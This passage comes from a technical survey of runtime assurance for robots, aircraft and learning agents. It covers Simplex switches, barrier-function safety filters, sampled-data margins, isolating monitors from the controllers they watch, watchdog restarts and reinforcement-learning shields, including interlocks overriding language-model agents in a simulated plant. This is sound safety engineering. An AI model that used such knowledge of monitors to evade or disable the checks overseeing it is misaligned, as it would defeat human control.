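The third step needs the known set because a simulation has to end somewhere, and five seconds without a collision do not rule out a collision in the sixth. For a ground robot, the known set can be "standing still, clear of obstacles". An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers may use a circle that it can fly repeatedly, and a spacecraft's designers may use a stable orbit. Such sets are much easier to find than the whole viability kernel.

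Simulation can also let the monitor allow some safe states that a cautious precomputed set excludes. With the ellipse as the known set, the monitor would simulate the weight's motion from 0.95, find that it enters the ellipse without breaking a limit, and not intervene. The F-16's ground-collision monitor also uses simulation, projecting the path of its roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre and comparing it with stored terrain data.

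On the wall problem, Hobbs and colleagues found that the monitor with a precomputed boundary and the one that simulated its fallback behaved nearly identically. They started the vehicle 1.75 metres from the wall, had the controller accelerate at full strength and let the monitor check ten times a second. Differences between the two approaches appear in harder problems.

Simulation moves the computation from design time to run time, and the machine has to repeat it at every check. But simulation adapts more easily to change. If the robot picks up a heavy load or a new obstacle appears, the monitor can put new numbers into the simulation, whereas a precomputed boundary may have to be computed again. How cautious the monitor is depends on the fallback it simulates, because it treats a state as unsafe if that fallback would fail, even when another manoeuvre would work.

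The main weakness of simulation is that forecast errors grow with the length of the forecast. An acceleration of 0.1 metres per second squared missing from the model shifts the predicted position by 20 centimetres after two seconds and by 80 centimetres after four. A precomputed boundary is no more accurate if it comes from the same faulty model, but engineers have more time to allow for the worst case. They can also combine the approaches by computing a larger set beforehand, which lets the simulated manoeuvre end sooner and so allows a shorter forecast.

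Both approaches can take model error into account. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, distinguish two ways of describing it: as a disturbance with a known maximum, or as a probability distribution. In the wall example, suppose that wind or a slope can push the vehicle forwards with up to 0.2 metres per second squared. Full braking then achieves only 0.8, and the highest recoverable speed at 8 metres drops from 4 to about 3.6 metres per second. A monitor that simulates its fallback has to follow a whole bundle of possible paths and check that all of them end in the known set. Probabilities can allow a less cautious boundary, but Schoellig and colleagues note that some learned models are overconfident if engineers assumed the wrong form of equation. (Weaker brakes and wrong measurements also move the boundary, and they raise problems of their own.)

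### What happens between two checks

A monitor on a computer does not watch continuously. It checks, waits and checks again, and the controller can do harm in the meantime.

*SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, requires a monitor that checks every Δ seconds to look 2Δ ahead. The monitor computes every state the system could reach in that time under any commands, and switches to the fallback if any of those states is unacceptable. If it looked only Δ ahead, the system could stay acceptable until the next check but leave the fallback no time to act. Looking 2Δ ahead means that the monitor can wait until the next check and still leave the fallback Δ seconds.

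The same reasoning works for quantities other than distance. *SOTER* applies it to a drone's battery, where the invariant is that the charge must stay above zero. A drone high in the air with 1 per cent left satisfies the invariant, but it may be unable to land safely. The monitor therefore takes the most charge that any commands could use in 2Δ and adds the charge needed to land from the greatest height the drone has reached. When the battery falls below that sum, the fallback lands the drone.

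Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid computing all the reachable states. They find the fastest rate at which any command could make a function like *h* fall from the current state, and multiply that rate by the time between checks. The monitor switches to the fallback when *h* is below this product. Suppose the vehicle is approaching the wall at 4 metres per second and the monitor checks ten times a second. Full acceleration would make *h* fall at 16 per second, or by 1.6 between checks, so the monitor would step in at distances below 8.8 metres.

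This is almost right, but the vehicle would also speed up during that tenth of a second, so *h* would fall by 1.62. A vehicle that just passed the check at 8.8 metres would be unrecoverable by one centimetre at the next check.

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021) address errors of this kind in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*. They show that a condition that guarantees safety when it holds continuously may not do so when it holds only at the checks. They therefore add a margin based on how much the rate of change can itself change before the next check. One version of the margin grows with the square of the interval between checks. For the vehicle at the wall, it is one centimetre with ten checks a second, exactly the amount that was missing, and 25 centimetres with two checks a second. In simulations of a wheeled robot avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new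 orientation, the new margins let the systems complete tasks that an older, more cautious method made impossible.

Designers can also accept a small overshoot. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the errors caused by periodic checking are small enough, the system stays within a slightly enlarged version of the intended set. This is harmless if the designers left a margin outside the set, but not if the set extends right up to a hazard such as a wall.

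The fallback may also recalculate its steering only at intervals and hold each command in between, in which case it will not follow the smooth path its designers analysed. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) therefore redefines the recoverable set for a fallback with held commands. Holding commands makes no difference to a fallback that just brakes at full strength, which is another advantage of simple fallbacks.

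Simulated paths also consist of separate points. At 10 metres per second, points a tenth of a second apart are a metre apart on the ground, so the monitor could miss a narrow post between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider such approximations good enough for most practical purposes. When more precision is needed, engineers can simulate in finer steps or treat obstacles as slightly larger than they are.

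### The cost of acting early

Together, these margins reduce the space and time in which the controller can operate. In the *SOTER* experiments, a drone flew between four points among obstacles. The flight took 10 seconds on average with the unverified controller alone, which could cause collisions, 24 seconds with the fallback alone, and 14 seconds with the monitor switching between the two. A longer interval between checks would have pushed the switching boundary further from the obstacles, so the slow fallback would have flown more of the route.

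The monitor also has to decide when to give control back. If it did this as soon as the system was back inside the boundary, the controller might immediately cross the boundary again, and control would switch rapidly between the two. *SOTER* therefore waits until the system is in a region from which no commands could cause a violation within 2Δ. Mehmood and colleagues use a higher threshold for returning control than for taking it away.

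A person at the controls may not want an early intervention, even a safe one. In 1995 researchers had test pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they felt they had to. The results set the standard for the F-16's monitor. Its designers count an intervention as nuisance-free if delaying the recovery manoeuvre by less than 1.5 seconds would have made the aircraft scrape the ground.

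## Where does the monitor sit, and what must be kept separate from the system it watches?

A monitor that works out when to brake also needs a connection to the brakes. Its position in the system determines which data it receives, which commands it can change, and which faults it shares with the controller.

### Listening and blocking

The least intrusive monitor reads the system's messages without sending any. In many vehicles, the sensors, computers and actuators exchange these messages over a *data bus*, a shared set of wires. The monitor can compare the measured speed with a limit, or the controller's commands with what the vehicle then does. It cannot read anything that stays inside the controller, and it can only report what it finds.

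Copilot, a NASA research tool for writing monitors, applies the same idea inside a computer. Its monitors read the controller's variables from shared memory at regular intervals, as Goodloe explains in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*. Adding code to the controller to report every event would give a more complete record, but it could disrupt the controller's timing, and regulators might require a new certification. Reading at intervals avoids both problems, though the monitor may miss a change that comes and goes between readings.

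A monitor can prevent unsafe actions only if it sits between the controller and the actuators, so that every command passes through it. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) describes one such design, BlueBox, in which a verified safety core on its own hardware blocks commands that would flip a drone or take it out of its geofence. Shields for learning agents can sit in the same place.

Blocking a command is often not enough. If a robot is already rolling towards a wall, blocking its command to accelerate leaves it rolling. The monitor therefore needs another command to send, and the two main designs, the switch and the filter, obtain it in different ways.

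(Engineers can also intervene further upstream. A *reference governor* changes the target that the controller receives, such as a desired speed. This works only if the controller responds to targets in a known way, because its commands still go straight to the motors. Hobbs and colleagues do not count it as runtime assurance.)

### The switch

The Simplex architecture has a complete second controller on standby as a fallback. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The main controller drives the machine in normal operation, while the fallback controller computes its own command from the same state. A boundary check determines whether the machine would remain recoverable under the main controller's command, and the decision logic uses the result to choose which command goes to the actuators.

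Running these parts in the right order can ensure that a safe command is in place even if the main controller hangs or the decision logic never runs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) describes a design in which the fallback runs first in every control cycle and places its command in the actuators' buffer. The main controller runs next. The decision logic runs last and overwrites the fallback's command only if it finds the main controller's command safe.

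### Handing control back

Once the fallback has taken over, the decision logic needs a rule for ending the intervention. An *unlatched* switch returns control as soon as the boundary check passes again. A *latched* switch keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds.

An unlatched switch can use up most of the vehicle's stopping margin. Suppose the vehicle is approaching the wall at 2 metres per second, the controller keeps commanding full acceleration, and the monitor checks ten times a second whether the vehicle would still be recoverable at the next check. At 2.4 metres from the wall it would not be, so the fallback brakes. A tenth of a second later, the vehicle has slowed just enough to remain recoverable after another tenth of a second of acceleration, so an unlatched switch returns control to the controller. At the following check the fallback has to brake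 again, now with one centimetre to spare. A latched switch would have kept braking, and the vehicle would have stopped 40 centimetres from the wall.

Rapid switching also wears out actuators and is unpleasant for passengers. Mehmood and colleagues partly remedy this by using a higher threshold for returning control. A true latch may hold for a fixed time, until the machine reaches a particular configuration, or until a person investigates the problem and restarts the computer. The F-16's monitor latches its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

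The release rule also determines what the fallback must be able to do. If control returns within seconds, the fallback needs only one manoeuvre, such as braking or pulling up. If the main controller stays off, the fallback must finish the journey, so it is a larger program and harder to verify. Hobbs and colleagues call the first kind a recovery controller and the second a reversionary controller.

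### The filter

A safety filter has no need to choose between two complete controllers. It looks for the permitted command closest to the one requested. If *r* is the requested command and *u* the command that goes to the actuators, the filter solves this problem at every step:

minimise (*u* − *r*)² subject to d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*.

As before, *h* is positive inside the recoverable set and zero at its edge. The constraint lets *h* fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so at the edge *h* may not fall at all. The designer chooses the constant of proportionality, α. With α = 0.5 per second, *h* takes at least 1.4 seconds to halve, whatever the controller requests.

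For the vehicle and the wall, *h* is twice the distance *d* minus the square of the speed *v*, and it changes at the rate −2*v*(1 + *u*). Putting these into the constraint gives an upper limit on the acceleration:

*u* ≤ α(2*d* − *v*²)/(2*v*) − 1.

Suppose again that the speed is 2 metres per second and the controller requests full acceleration, *r* = 1. At 8 metres *h* is 12, and the limit is 0.5 × 12/4 − 1 = 0.5, so the filter halves the requested acceleration. At 3 metres *h* is 2, the limit is −0.75, and the vehicle brakes at three-quarters of its full strength. A switch with ten checks a second behaves quite differently at the same speed:

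| Distance to the wall | Command from the switch | Command from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 | 1 |
| 8 m | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 m | 1 | 0 |
| 3 m | 1 | −0.75 |
| 2.4 m | −1 | −0.9 |
| 2 m | −1 | −1 |

The filter starts to intervene just inside 10 metres, where the vehicle is in no immediate danger, and gradually turns acceleration into braking. The switch does not intervene for another seven and a half metres, and then brakes as hard as it can. A larger α makes the filter behave more like the switch. With α = 2, it would allow full acceleration down to 4 metres and would still let the vehicle hold its speed at 3 metres.

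Both designs are equally safe in this example, since both keep *h* from falling below zero. The choice depends on the drawbacks of each kind of intervention. Passengers would probably prefer the filter, while someone testing an experimental controller might prefer the switch, because it leaves more of the controller's behaviour unaltered. When Hobbs and colleagues simulated both, the filters were slightly more cautious because of the α term.

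The filter needs more mathematics while the machine is running, because it has to know how each possible command would change *h*. If commands enter the equations of motion linearly, finding the closest permitted command is a *quadratic program*, a standard problem that computers solve quickly. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that for other systems it is hard to guarantee an answer in time, and that actuator limits or conflicting constraints can leave no permitted command. At the wall, a permitted command always exists, because full braking holds *h* constant and so satisfies the constraint. In principle, a filter with a precomputed recoverable set needs no fallback, but Hobbs and colleagues still recommend one in case the search fails.

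Researchers disagree about which design produces jerky commands. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the problem to switches and describe filters as smooth, whereas Jäger and colleagues reject filters partly because they "chatter" near the boundary. Judging by the formula for the wall, both seem partly right. If the measured distance is wrong by 10 centimetres near the threshold, the switch can jump from full acceleration to full braking. At 2 metres per second, the same error moves the filter's limit by only 0.025, but at 0.1 metres per second it moves the limit by 0.5, because the acceleration then has little immediate effect on *h*. A filter is therefore smooth where the command strongly affects *h*, but can be jerky where the effect is weak and the measurements are noisy.

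### Several limits at once

An aircraft has to avoid the ground, other aircraft and prohibited airspace, and each may need a different manoeuvre. ASTM F3269, ASTM International's standard for runtime assurance on unmanned aircraft, handles this with several recovery functions side by side. In the layout Hobbs and colleagues describe, one switch sits between the aircraft and every source of commands, and selects either the main controller or one of the recovery functions. The first edition of the standard followed the Simplex design, and the second also allows filters.

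The switch then has to decide what to do if two limits are at risk at the same time. The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, a network of separate monitors, deals with the most critical threat first, as a pilot would. It might cross a geofence while climbing to avoid the ground. Whether that is acceptable depends on what is behind the geofence. An integrated design such as the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System can search for a single manoeuvre that avoids both the ground and the other aircraft, but it costs much more and takes longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify individually, but they make the switch harder to verify.

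Monitors can also sit at different levels of the same control system. In a nested design for a drone, the innermost monitor keeps the aircraft stable, and the next one checks the commands that steer it towards each waypoint. Further out, one monitor checks whether the waypoints are safe and another checks the assignment of tasks.

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested what the upper levels add by giving simulated cars faulty high-level commands, such as routes that skipped a required checkpoint, entered a restricted area or used up the fuel allowance. Monitors that checked only for collisions and similar dangers detected none of these faults in 108 runs each. With a Simplex switch of this kind, the cars completed 44 per cent of their missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the car could still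 complete its mission raised the figure to 73 per cent and roughly halved violations of restricted areas, from 0.31 to 0.15. Missing a checkpoint is not necessarily dangerous, so much of this improvement concerns reliability rather than safety. The result for restricted areas is more relevant here, because a low-level monitor cannot detect that an empty, drivable road is off limits without the map.

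Nested monitors can depend on one another. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a small rover that must never run out of power. When its battery gets low, the mission planner's fallback sends it back to the last charging station. Calculating when to turn back requires knowing how much energy the return trip will take. The navigation fallback guarantees that the trip back uses no more energy than the trip out, but the main navigation controller does not. So when the planner switches to its fallback, navigation has to switch as well, even if nothing is wrong with its steering.

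Phan and colleagues handle this with *contracts*, which state what each component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. Suppose the planner guarantees that the rover stays powered as long as the return trip uses no more energy than the trip out. If navigation guarantees that condition, the two together keep the rover powered. This lets engineers build the proof one component at a time. Without contracts, they would have to analyse every combination of main controllers and fallbacks, which is 1,024 for ten components.

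### Choosing among several fallbacks

A monitor may also have several fallbacks for the same danger. Jäger and colleagues built a system with two for a parcel-delivery robot that must stay within one metre of its planned path. Both steer the robot back to the path, one at 1 metre per second and the other at 1.5. The slower one can recover the robot from more states, while the faster one finishes sooner.

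Whether a fallback can recover the robot also depends on how sharply the path bends, so the researchers computed the recoverable states in advance for many narrow ranges of curvature. While the robot drives, the monitor estimates the curvature ahead and uses only states that are recoverable throughout the relevant ranges. It lets the main controller continue as long as at least one fallback could still recover the robot after the next command. During a recovery, it can switch from the slower fallback to the faster one once the robot reaches a state the faster one can handle.

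In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never left the one-metre band. With both fallbacks, the monitor let the controller stray slightly farther before stepping in, 44 centimetres on average compared with 41 and 39 centimetres with either one alone. Recovery took about 2.5 seconds, between the times of the two single fallbacks.

The physical robot did much worse at first. With a look-ahead of only one control period (0.05 seconds), every version broke the limit, and in one run the robot ended up more than 11 metres from the path. The equations left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delay. With a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds, each fallback used alone stayed within the limit, but the combination broke it in three of 43 interventions, by up to 11 centimetres. All three happened when the monitor switched directly to the faster fallback. Only a look-ahead of 0.75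 seconds kept every version within the limit, with deviations below 69 centimetres.

The second fallback allowed the robot a few more centimetres of freedom in theory, but it needed a longer safety margin in practice. In a final test, a neural network drove the robot on an urban track with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path over three runs, with about one short intervention per run. Three runs are too few to show whether that margin is enough, particularly as the robot had already exceeded the limit in the circular tests at half a second.

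### Keeping the monitor apart

All of these designs fail if the fault that makes the controller dangerous also disables the monitor. Early Simplex designs had this weakness because the controller, fallback and decision logic ran as programs on the same computer. If the operating system crashed, the fallback and decision logic stopped too.

Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, dealt with this by moving the fallback and decision logic to a dedicated FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. The main controller stayed in software on an ordinary processor. They tested the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base. The design withstood the faults they deliberately introduced into the control software and the operating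 system. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker.

*S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) extended the design to cover deliberate attacks. Its starting point was Stuxnet, malicious software that changed the speed of motors in an industrial plant while the operators' displays showed normal operation. In S3A, the trusted chip still checks the physical state, but it also measures how long the control program takes to run. The timing of such programs is so regular that a deviation of as little as 0.6 microseconds can reveal that something else is running. If an attacker imitates the timing, the chip can still hand control to the fallback when the machine's physical state becomes dangerous.

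This protection assumes that nobody can tamper with the chip and that engineers install updates on site. A car that receives its software over the air would need a different arrangement, or at least an update channel that cannot reach the monitor. The chip also needs correct sensor readings, which separate processors do nothing to ensure.

Separation involves the power supply as well as the processor. Goodloe lists voltage spikes among the hardware faults that a monitor has to survive, and a shared power supply would pass the same spike to both computers. If the monitor has its own supply, designers also have to decide what happens when that supply fails. A brake that engages when it loses power is safe on a ground robot, but cutting the motors of a flying drone can make it crash.

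When the monitor and the controller do share a computer, the operating system has to keep them apart. ARINC 653, a specification for aircraft operating systems, divides the computer into *partitions*. Each partition has its own memory and its own share of processor time, so a faulty program in one cannot overwrite another's data or use its processor time. Copilot's developers have put monitors in their own partitions, where they read the controller's state through restricted channels. Partitioning also keeps a monitor that misses a deadline from delaying the controller. It is cheaper than adding a second computer, but both programs still depend on the same processor and operating system.

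The controller must also be unable to change the monitor. It should be able to send the monitor its state and proposed command, but not alter a threshold, overwrite the monitor's program or switch the monitor off. This matters even without an attacker, because a programming error can write to the wrong part of memory. Physical separation does not help if engineers copy the same faulty routine into both programs. A number too large for its storage space would then stop both at the same moment.

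### Restarting instead of duplicating

Extra hardware adds cost and weight, and some machines have no room for it. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) argues that complete isolation on most off-the-shelf multi-core computers requires two separate boards. It proposes using a single board and restarting it instead.

The method of Abdi and colleagues shows how this works. A *watchdog*, a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless software resets it in time, stands guard over the fallback:

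1. Each time the fallback finishes, it records the time in memory that survives a restart.
2. A small monitoring program checks this record at the moment by which the fallback should have finished.
3. If the record is up to date, the program resets the watchdog. Otherwise it does nothing, and the watchdog restarts the whole computer.
4. The computer loads a fresh copy of all its software from read-only memory and repeats whatever safety-critical work the restart interrupted.

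If the operating system freezes, the monitoring program freezes too, and the watchdog timer expires. The design can therefore detect a failure in its own software without having to diagnose the cause.

The machine keeps moving during a restart, so designers have to count the restart time as part of the delay before braking. Repeating interrupted work also takes time. In an example from Abdi and colleagues, three tasks share a processor and all meet their deadlines when there is no restart. A restart at time 10 forces the longest task to begin again after it has completed three of its four units of work. It then misses its deadline at time 22, even though the restart itself is assumed to take no time. Engineers have to check such schedules beforehand, and the guarantee holds only if faults are far enough apart.

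The method also makes the strong assumption that faults can stop the fallback and the decision logic from producing output, but cannot alter that output or the sensor readings. Restarting the computer would not fix a mistake in the fallback's design, since it would reload the same mistake each time.

Researchers have used restarts against attackers too. In *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017), the fallback updates the actuators' command at least once after every restart, which keeps the machine within a safe region. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) describes an earlier scheme in which an external hardware timer triggers the next restart. Software can set this timer only once between restarts, so an intruder who arrives after it is set cannot postpone the restart. The intruder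 may well return after the restart, and the scheme relies on restarting before the machine can leave the recoverable states.

### Independent or built in?

The more separate a monitor is from the system it watches, the less information it usually has. A monitor with its own chip and distance sensor has no access to the controller's plans, so it may brake for a wall the robot was about to steer around. A monitor inside the control software can read the planned path, the map and the perception system's uncertainty estimates, which helps it avoid some false alarms.

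Even a built-in monitor may not get all the data it needs. Goodloe reports that closed hardware and proprietary restrictions are often a serious obstacle and have sometimes stopped progress altogether.

Even a monitor with a narrow task may need a lot of information. The F-16's monitor must not start its pull-up manoeuvre during landing or aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause an accident. It must also stay inactive when the aircraft is flying too slowly or a subsystem it relies on has failed. Checking each of these conditions requires another input, through which a fault elsewhere can reach the monitor.

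A built-in monitor shares the controller's memory and libraries, and crashes when it does. A programmer who changes the controller may also change the monitor by accident. For limits that depend on a few measurements, such as distance and speed, an independent monitor seems the better choice and should have final control over the actuators. Checks that need more information can also run inside the control software. If they fail, the vehicle anticipates fewer hazards, but the independent monitor still enforces its limits. This arrangement gives little protection against hazards that only the checks inside the control software can recognise, such as a restricted road that looks like any other.

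### How engineers verify the monitor

An independent monitor is of little use if its own program is wrong. Goodloe's account of Copilot traces the possible errors from the written rule to the machine code, using the example of a rule that two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart.

The first possible error is in the rule itself. Experts at NASA had derived a formula for judging whether a planned manoeuvre keeps two aircraft far enough apart, and had tested it in simulations. Copilot's developers then proved that the formula has properties any correct version should have, such as giving the same verdict when the two aircraft are swapped. An automatic prover handled many of these properties, but a few involved continuous mathematics it couldn't handle, so a person had to guide those proofs.

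The second is in the translation of the rule into a program. The developers generated random rules and compared the results of the translated programs with those of a simple interpreter, which revealed several bugs. Later they had Copilot produce a formal statement of what each small piece of the program should compute, and used a separate tool to prove that each piece computed it. This was manageable because the translator breaks a long formula into many short functions.

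Computer arithmetic causes further trouble. One tool found a division by zero, caused by a variable that started at zero. Another warned that every operation on decimal numbers might produce a result too large to represent. For one function that the developers examined, this warning disappeared once they manually entered realistic limits on the aircraft's positions and speeds. So even this part of the proof depends on people supplying the right limits.

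Finally, a compiler can introduce errors when it turns the program into machine code. CompCert is a compiler with a proof that its output does what the original program specifies. The developers tried it, but it did not support many of the processors in their experiments.

Engineers must also verify the fallback, and Hobbs and colleagues describe two ways to do it. The traditional way is to prove in advance that the fallback works from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. The other is to let an unverified program, even a neural network, propose a recovery path, which a simple checker then simulates. If the checker rejects a new proposal, the machine can follow the last path that passed. Engineers then have to verify the checker and its simulation model, but not the program that proposes paths. The delivery robot's failures with a short look-ahead show how much can depend on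 that model.

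## When should the monitor prevent, and when should it correct?

A monitor that can apply the brakes can intervene preventively, by blocking or limiting what the controller may do, or correctively, by commanding its own action to bring the system back towards safe states. Authors draw the line between the two in different places.

### Where the line falls

If a controller requests full acceleration near a wall and the monitor sends full braking instead, the monitor has corrected the command and prevented a collision. If the robot was already inside the safety margin, the monitor is also correcting the robot's state. One author could therefore correctly call the braking preventive, and another could correctly call it corrective.

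Masson distinguishes prevention from correction by the effect on the system's state. In SMOF, an *interlock* blocks a change, which keeps the system in its warning state, while a *safety action* may change the state to make it safe again. Stopping the Kuka robot's folded arm from extending is an interlock, because the platform can keep driving fast as long as the arm stays folded. Braking the platform is a safety action. Both happen before the invariant fails, because SMOF assumes that catastrophic states are irreversible.

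*OperAItor* (2026) uses "interlock" in nearly the opposite sense. Agents based on language models operate its simulated chemical plant, while eleven interlocks monitor the plant and override the agents' commands with protective ones, such as opening a valve fully. In SMOF these would be safety actions.

A monitor can also intervene before an operation starts. *ROSMonitoring in Action* (2026) describes a monitor that does this for robots running ROS 2, a widely used software framework. In ROS 2, a long task such as driving across a room begins when one program sends a goal to another. The monitor checks each goal against the arm's position and whether the robot is already driving, and rejects the goal if accepting it would break an invariant. Neither the driving software nor the arm software could make this check alone, because each has access to only part of the robot's state.

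This kind of prevention does not stop a movement that is already under way. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) makes this distinction for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Withdrawing a permit there can stop a future operation from starting, but a hazardous operation already in progress may also need a protective action.

Post-posed shields both correct and prevent. They correct an agent's command by replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, which prevents the system from entering an unsafe state.

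### What a monitor can enforce by halting

Enforcement theory models a running system as a stream of events and describes which requirements a monitor can guarantee by changing that stream. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main designs. A *security automaton* lets events pass until the next one would break the requirement, then halts the system. An *edit automaton* can suppress a single event and let the rest continue, or insert events of its own. Other monitors hold events in a buffer and release them once the whole sequence is acceptable.

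A monitor that can only halt the system can enforce safety properties (nothing bad ever happens) by stopping it just before the event that would break one. It cannot enforce "the robot must send at least one position report", because a robot halted before its first report will never send one. A monitor that can insert events could send the report itself.

Physical machines add two conditions for prevention. The monitor must control the event that would cause the violation. It can block a command to accelerate, but it cannot stop a pedestrian from stepping into the road. The machine must also stay in allowed states when no new commands arrive. If the monitor halts the program that operates a water tank's inlet valve while the valve is open, water keeps flowing and the tank overflows.

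### Why delay suits software better

Payment software can hold a transfer until someone approves it, because the transfer is usually just as useful a minute later. A moving machine's commands go out of date much faster. If a braking command is buffered for half a second, a robot travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking 5 metres too late. Sarwar and colleagues consider buffering unsuitable for *reactive systems*, which must continually respond to their surroundings. Masson reports a similar argument by Bloem and colleagues and concludes that a monitor for such a system should instead prevent hazardous combinations of values.

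Some delays are still useful. In an example from Sarwar and colleagues, a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car in front. It starts 95 metres behind at 10 metres per second, while the car in front drives at a constant 13.9. The faulty controller sends one command a second, and without a monitor the gap eventually falls below 10 metres. The monitor changes the commands as follows:

- At 1 second the controller requests acceleration. The rules allow this only when the gap is at least 100 metres, so the monitor delays the command until 1.29 seconds, when the gap has grown enough.
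- At 5.22 seconds the gap falls below 100 metres, and the monitor inserts a command to hold the speed.
- At 9 seconds the controller requests acceleration again, and the monitor suppresses the request.
- At 10.67 seconds the monitor inserts a command to slow down.

The delay is harmless because it postpones a command that adds risk, and the car is in no danger while it waits. Delaying the command to slow down could have been dangerous. The two insertions also fall between the controller's once-a-second commands, so a monitor that could only edit those commands could not have made them.

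### Two kinds of shield

Shields apply the same ideas to *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two designs. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the chosen action only if it is unsafe.

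Both designs use the same calculation, which treats safety as a game between the system and its surroundings. At each step the surroundings make a move that the model allows, and the system then picks an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the set *W* of states from which the system can always stay safe, whatever the surroundings do. This is the set of recoverable states, computed for a simplified model with a finite number of states.

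If δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) is the state that follows when the system is in state *g*, observes *l* and takes action *a*, the preemptive shield offers the list

{*a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W*}.

The post-posed shield passes on the agent's action if it is in this list, and otherwise sends another action that is.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Each second, 0 to 1 litre flows out, and 1 to 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

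Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres before anyone may close it again. The level must stay below 100 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93. Closing the valve could lower the level by 3 litres, so the shield allows that only when the tank holds at least 4. A monitor that waited until the tank was nearly full would be unable to close the valve, because it would still be locked open.

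Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible, meaning they block an action only if the surroundings could then force a violation. This holds only relative to the model, so if the model allows an inflow of 3 litres a second that never occurs in practice, the shield will block actions that would have been safe.

Both shields keep the tank within the same limits, but a preemptive shield only works with an agent that can choose from a list of actions. A post-posed shield also works with a finished controller that has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, though, the designers have to decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. They can penalize the agent for requesting it or give the agent the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may still request unsafe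 actions.

### Does a shield make the agent worse?

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings: a robot on a grid, a car driving around a block, a submarine in the video game *Seaquest* and the water tank. The car moved 3 pixels per step and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees. The only information its shield received was which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded car, which was still crashing at the end of training.

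In the water tank, agents with and without a shield both learned the best strategy, but the shielded agents learned it much faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen without affecting performance. On the larger grid, where another robot circled the centre, only one agent found the best path. It had a shield, could rank three preferred actions, and received no penalty for corrections. Shielded agents that were penalised for corrections or could name only one action learned worse paths.

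In these tests the shields did not reduce performance and often improved it. The settings favoured the shields, because the researchers had written both the rules and the simplified models, and the models of the grids were exact.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*, Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) compared a *pre-shield*, which was active while the agent learned, with a *post-shield*, which was added only after training. They used five simulated systems: a random walk, a bouncing ball that the agent has to keep in play, a car following another car, a voltage converter and an oil pump. They repeated each training and evaluation ten times, with 1,000 test runs per repetition. They also tested agents that had no shield but were penalised for unsafe behaviour. Larger penalties made these agents safer, but not reliably safe.

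Agents trained with the shield performed better overall than agents that received it afterwards. The researchers examined the car in more detail. It had to follow the other car as closely as possible without crashing, and a lower cost means better driving. When a post-shield intervenes, several safe replacements may be available, so they also compared ways of choosing among them:

| Shield on the following car | Cost | Average interventions |
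|---|---|---|
| Active during training | 6,912 | Not applicable |
| Added later, random safe replacement | 11,371 | 13.5 |
| Added later, replacements chosen for low cost | 10,768 | 17.4 |
| Added later, replacements chosen for few interventions | 11,791 | 11.4 |

Training with the shield cut the cost by 39 per cent. An agent trained without it may learn a strategy that depends on unsafe moves, which a shield added later keeps interrupting. Among the shields added after training, the one that intervened most often had the lowest cost, so how rarely a shield intervenes is a poor measure of how well the system works.

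The names of the two designs can mislead here, because the post-posed shields of Alshiekh and colleagues also replaced actions during training, whereas Brorholt and colleagues applied their post-shields only after training. The result from Brorholt and colleagues is a good reason to train an agent with its shield on, but it is weak evidence on whether offering a list of safe actions works better than replacing unsafe ones.

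Their shields also lack a full guarantee. Computing every possible outcome was too slow, so they simulated outcomes from a few sample points in each small region of states. For the bouncing ball, this took 19 minutes at one setting, compared with 41 hours for a method that covers every outcome. They then tested the shields by having an agent choose actions at random for a million runs. They found an unsafe run when the shield used too few sample points on a coarser grid, but none with more points or a finer grid.

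### Time left and time needed

Designers can choose between prevention and correction by asking how much time the monitor has and how much it needs, whether the harm is reversible, whether a safe action exists, how serious a false alarm would be, and how certain the readings are. Time comes first because a lack of it can rule out correction.

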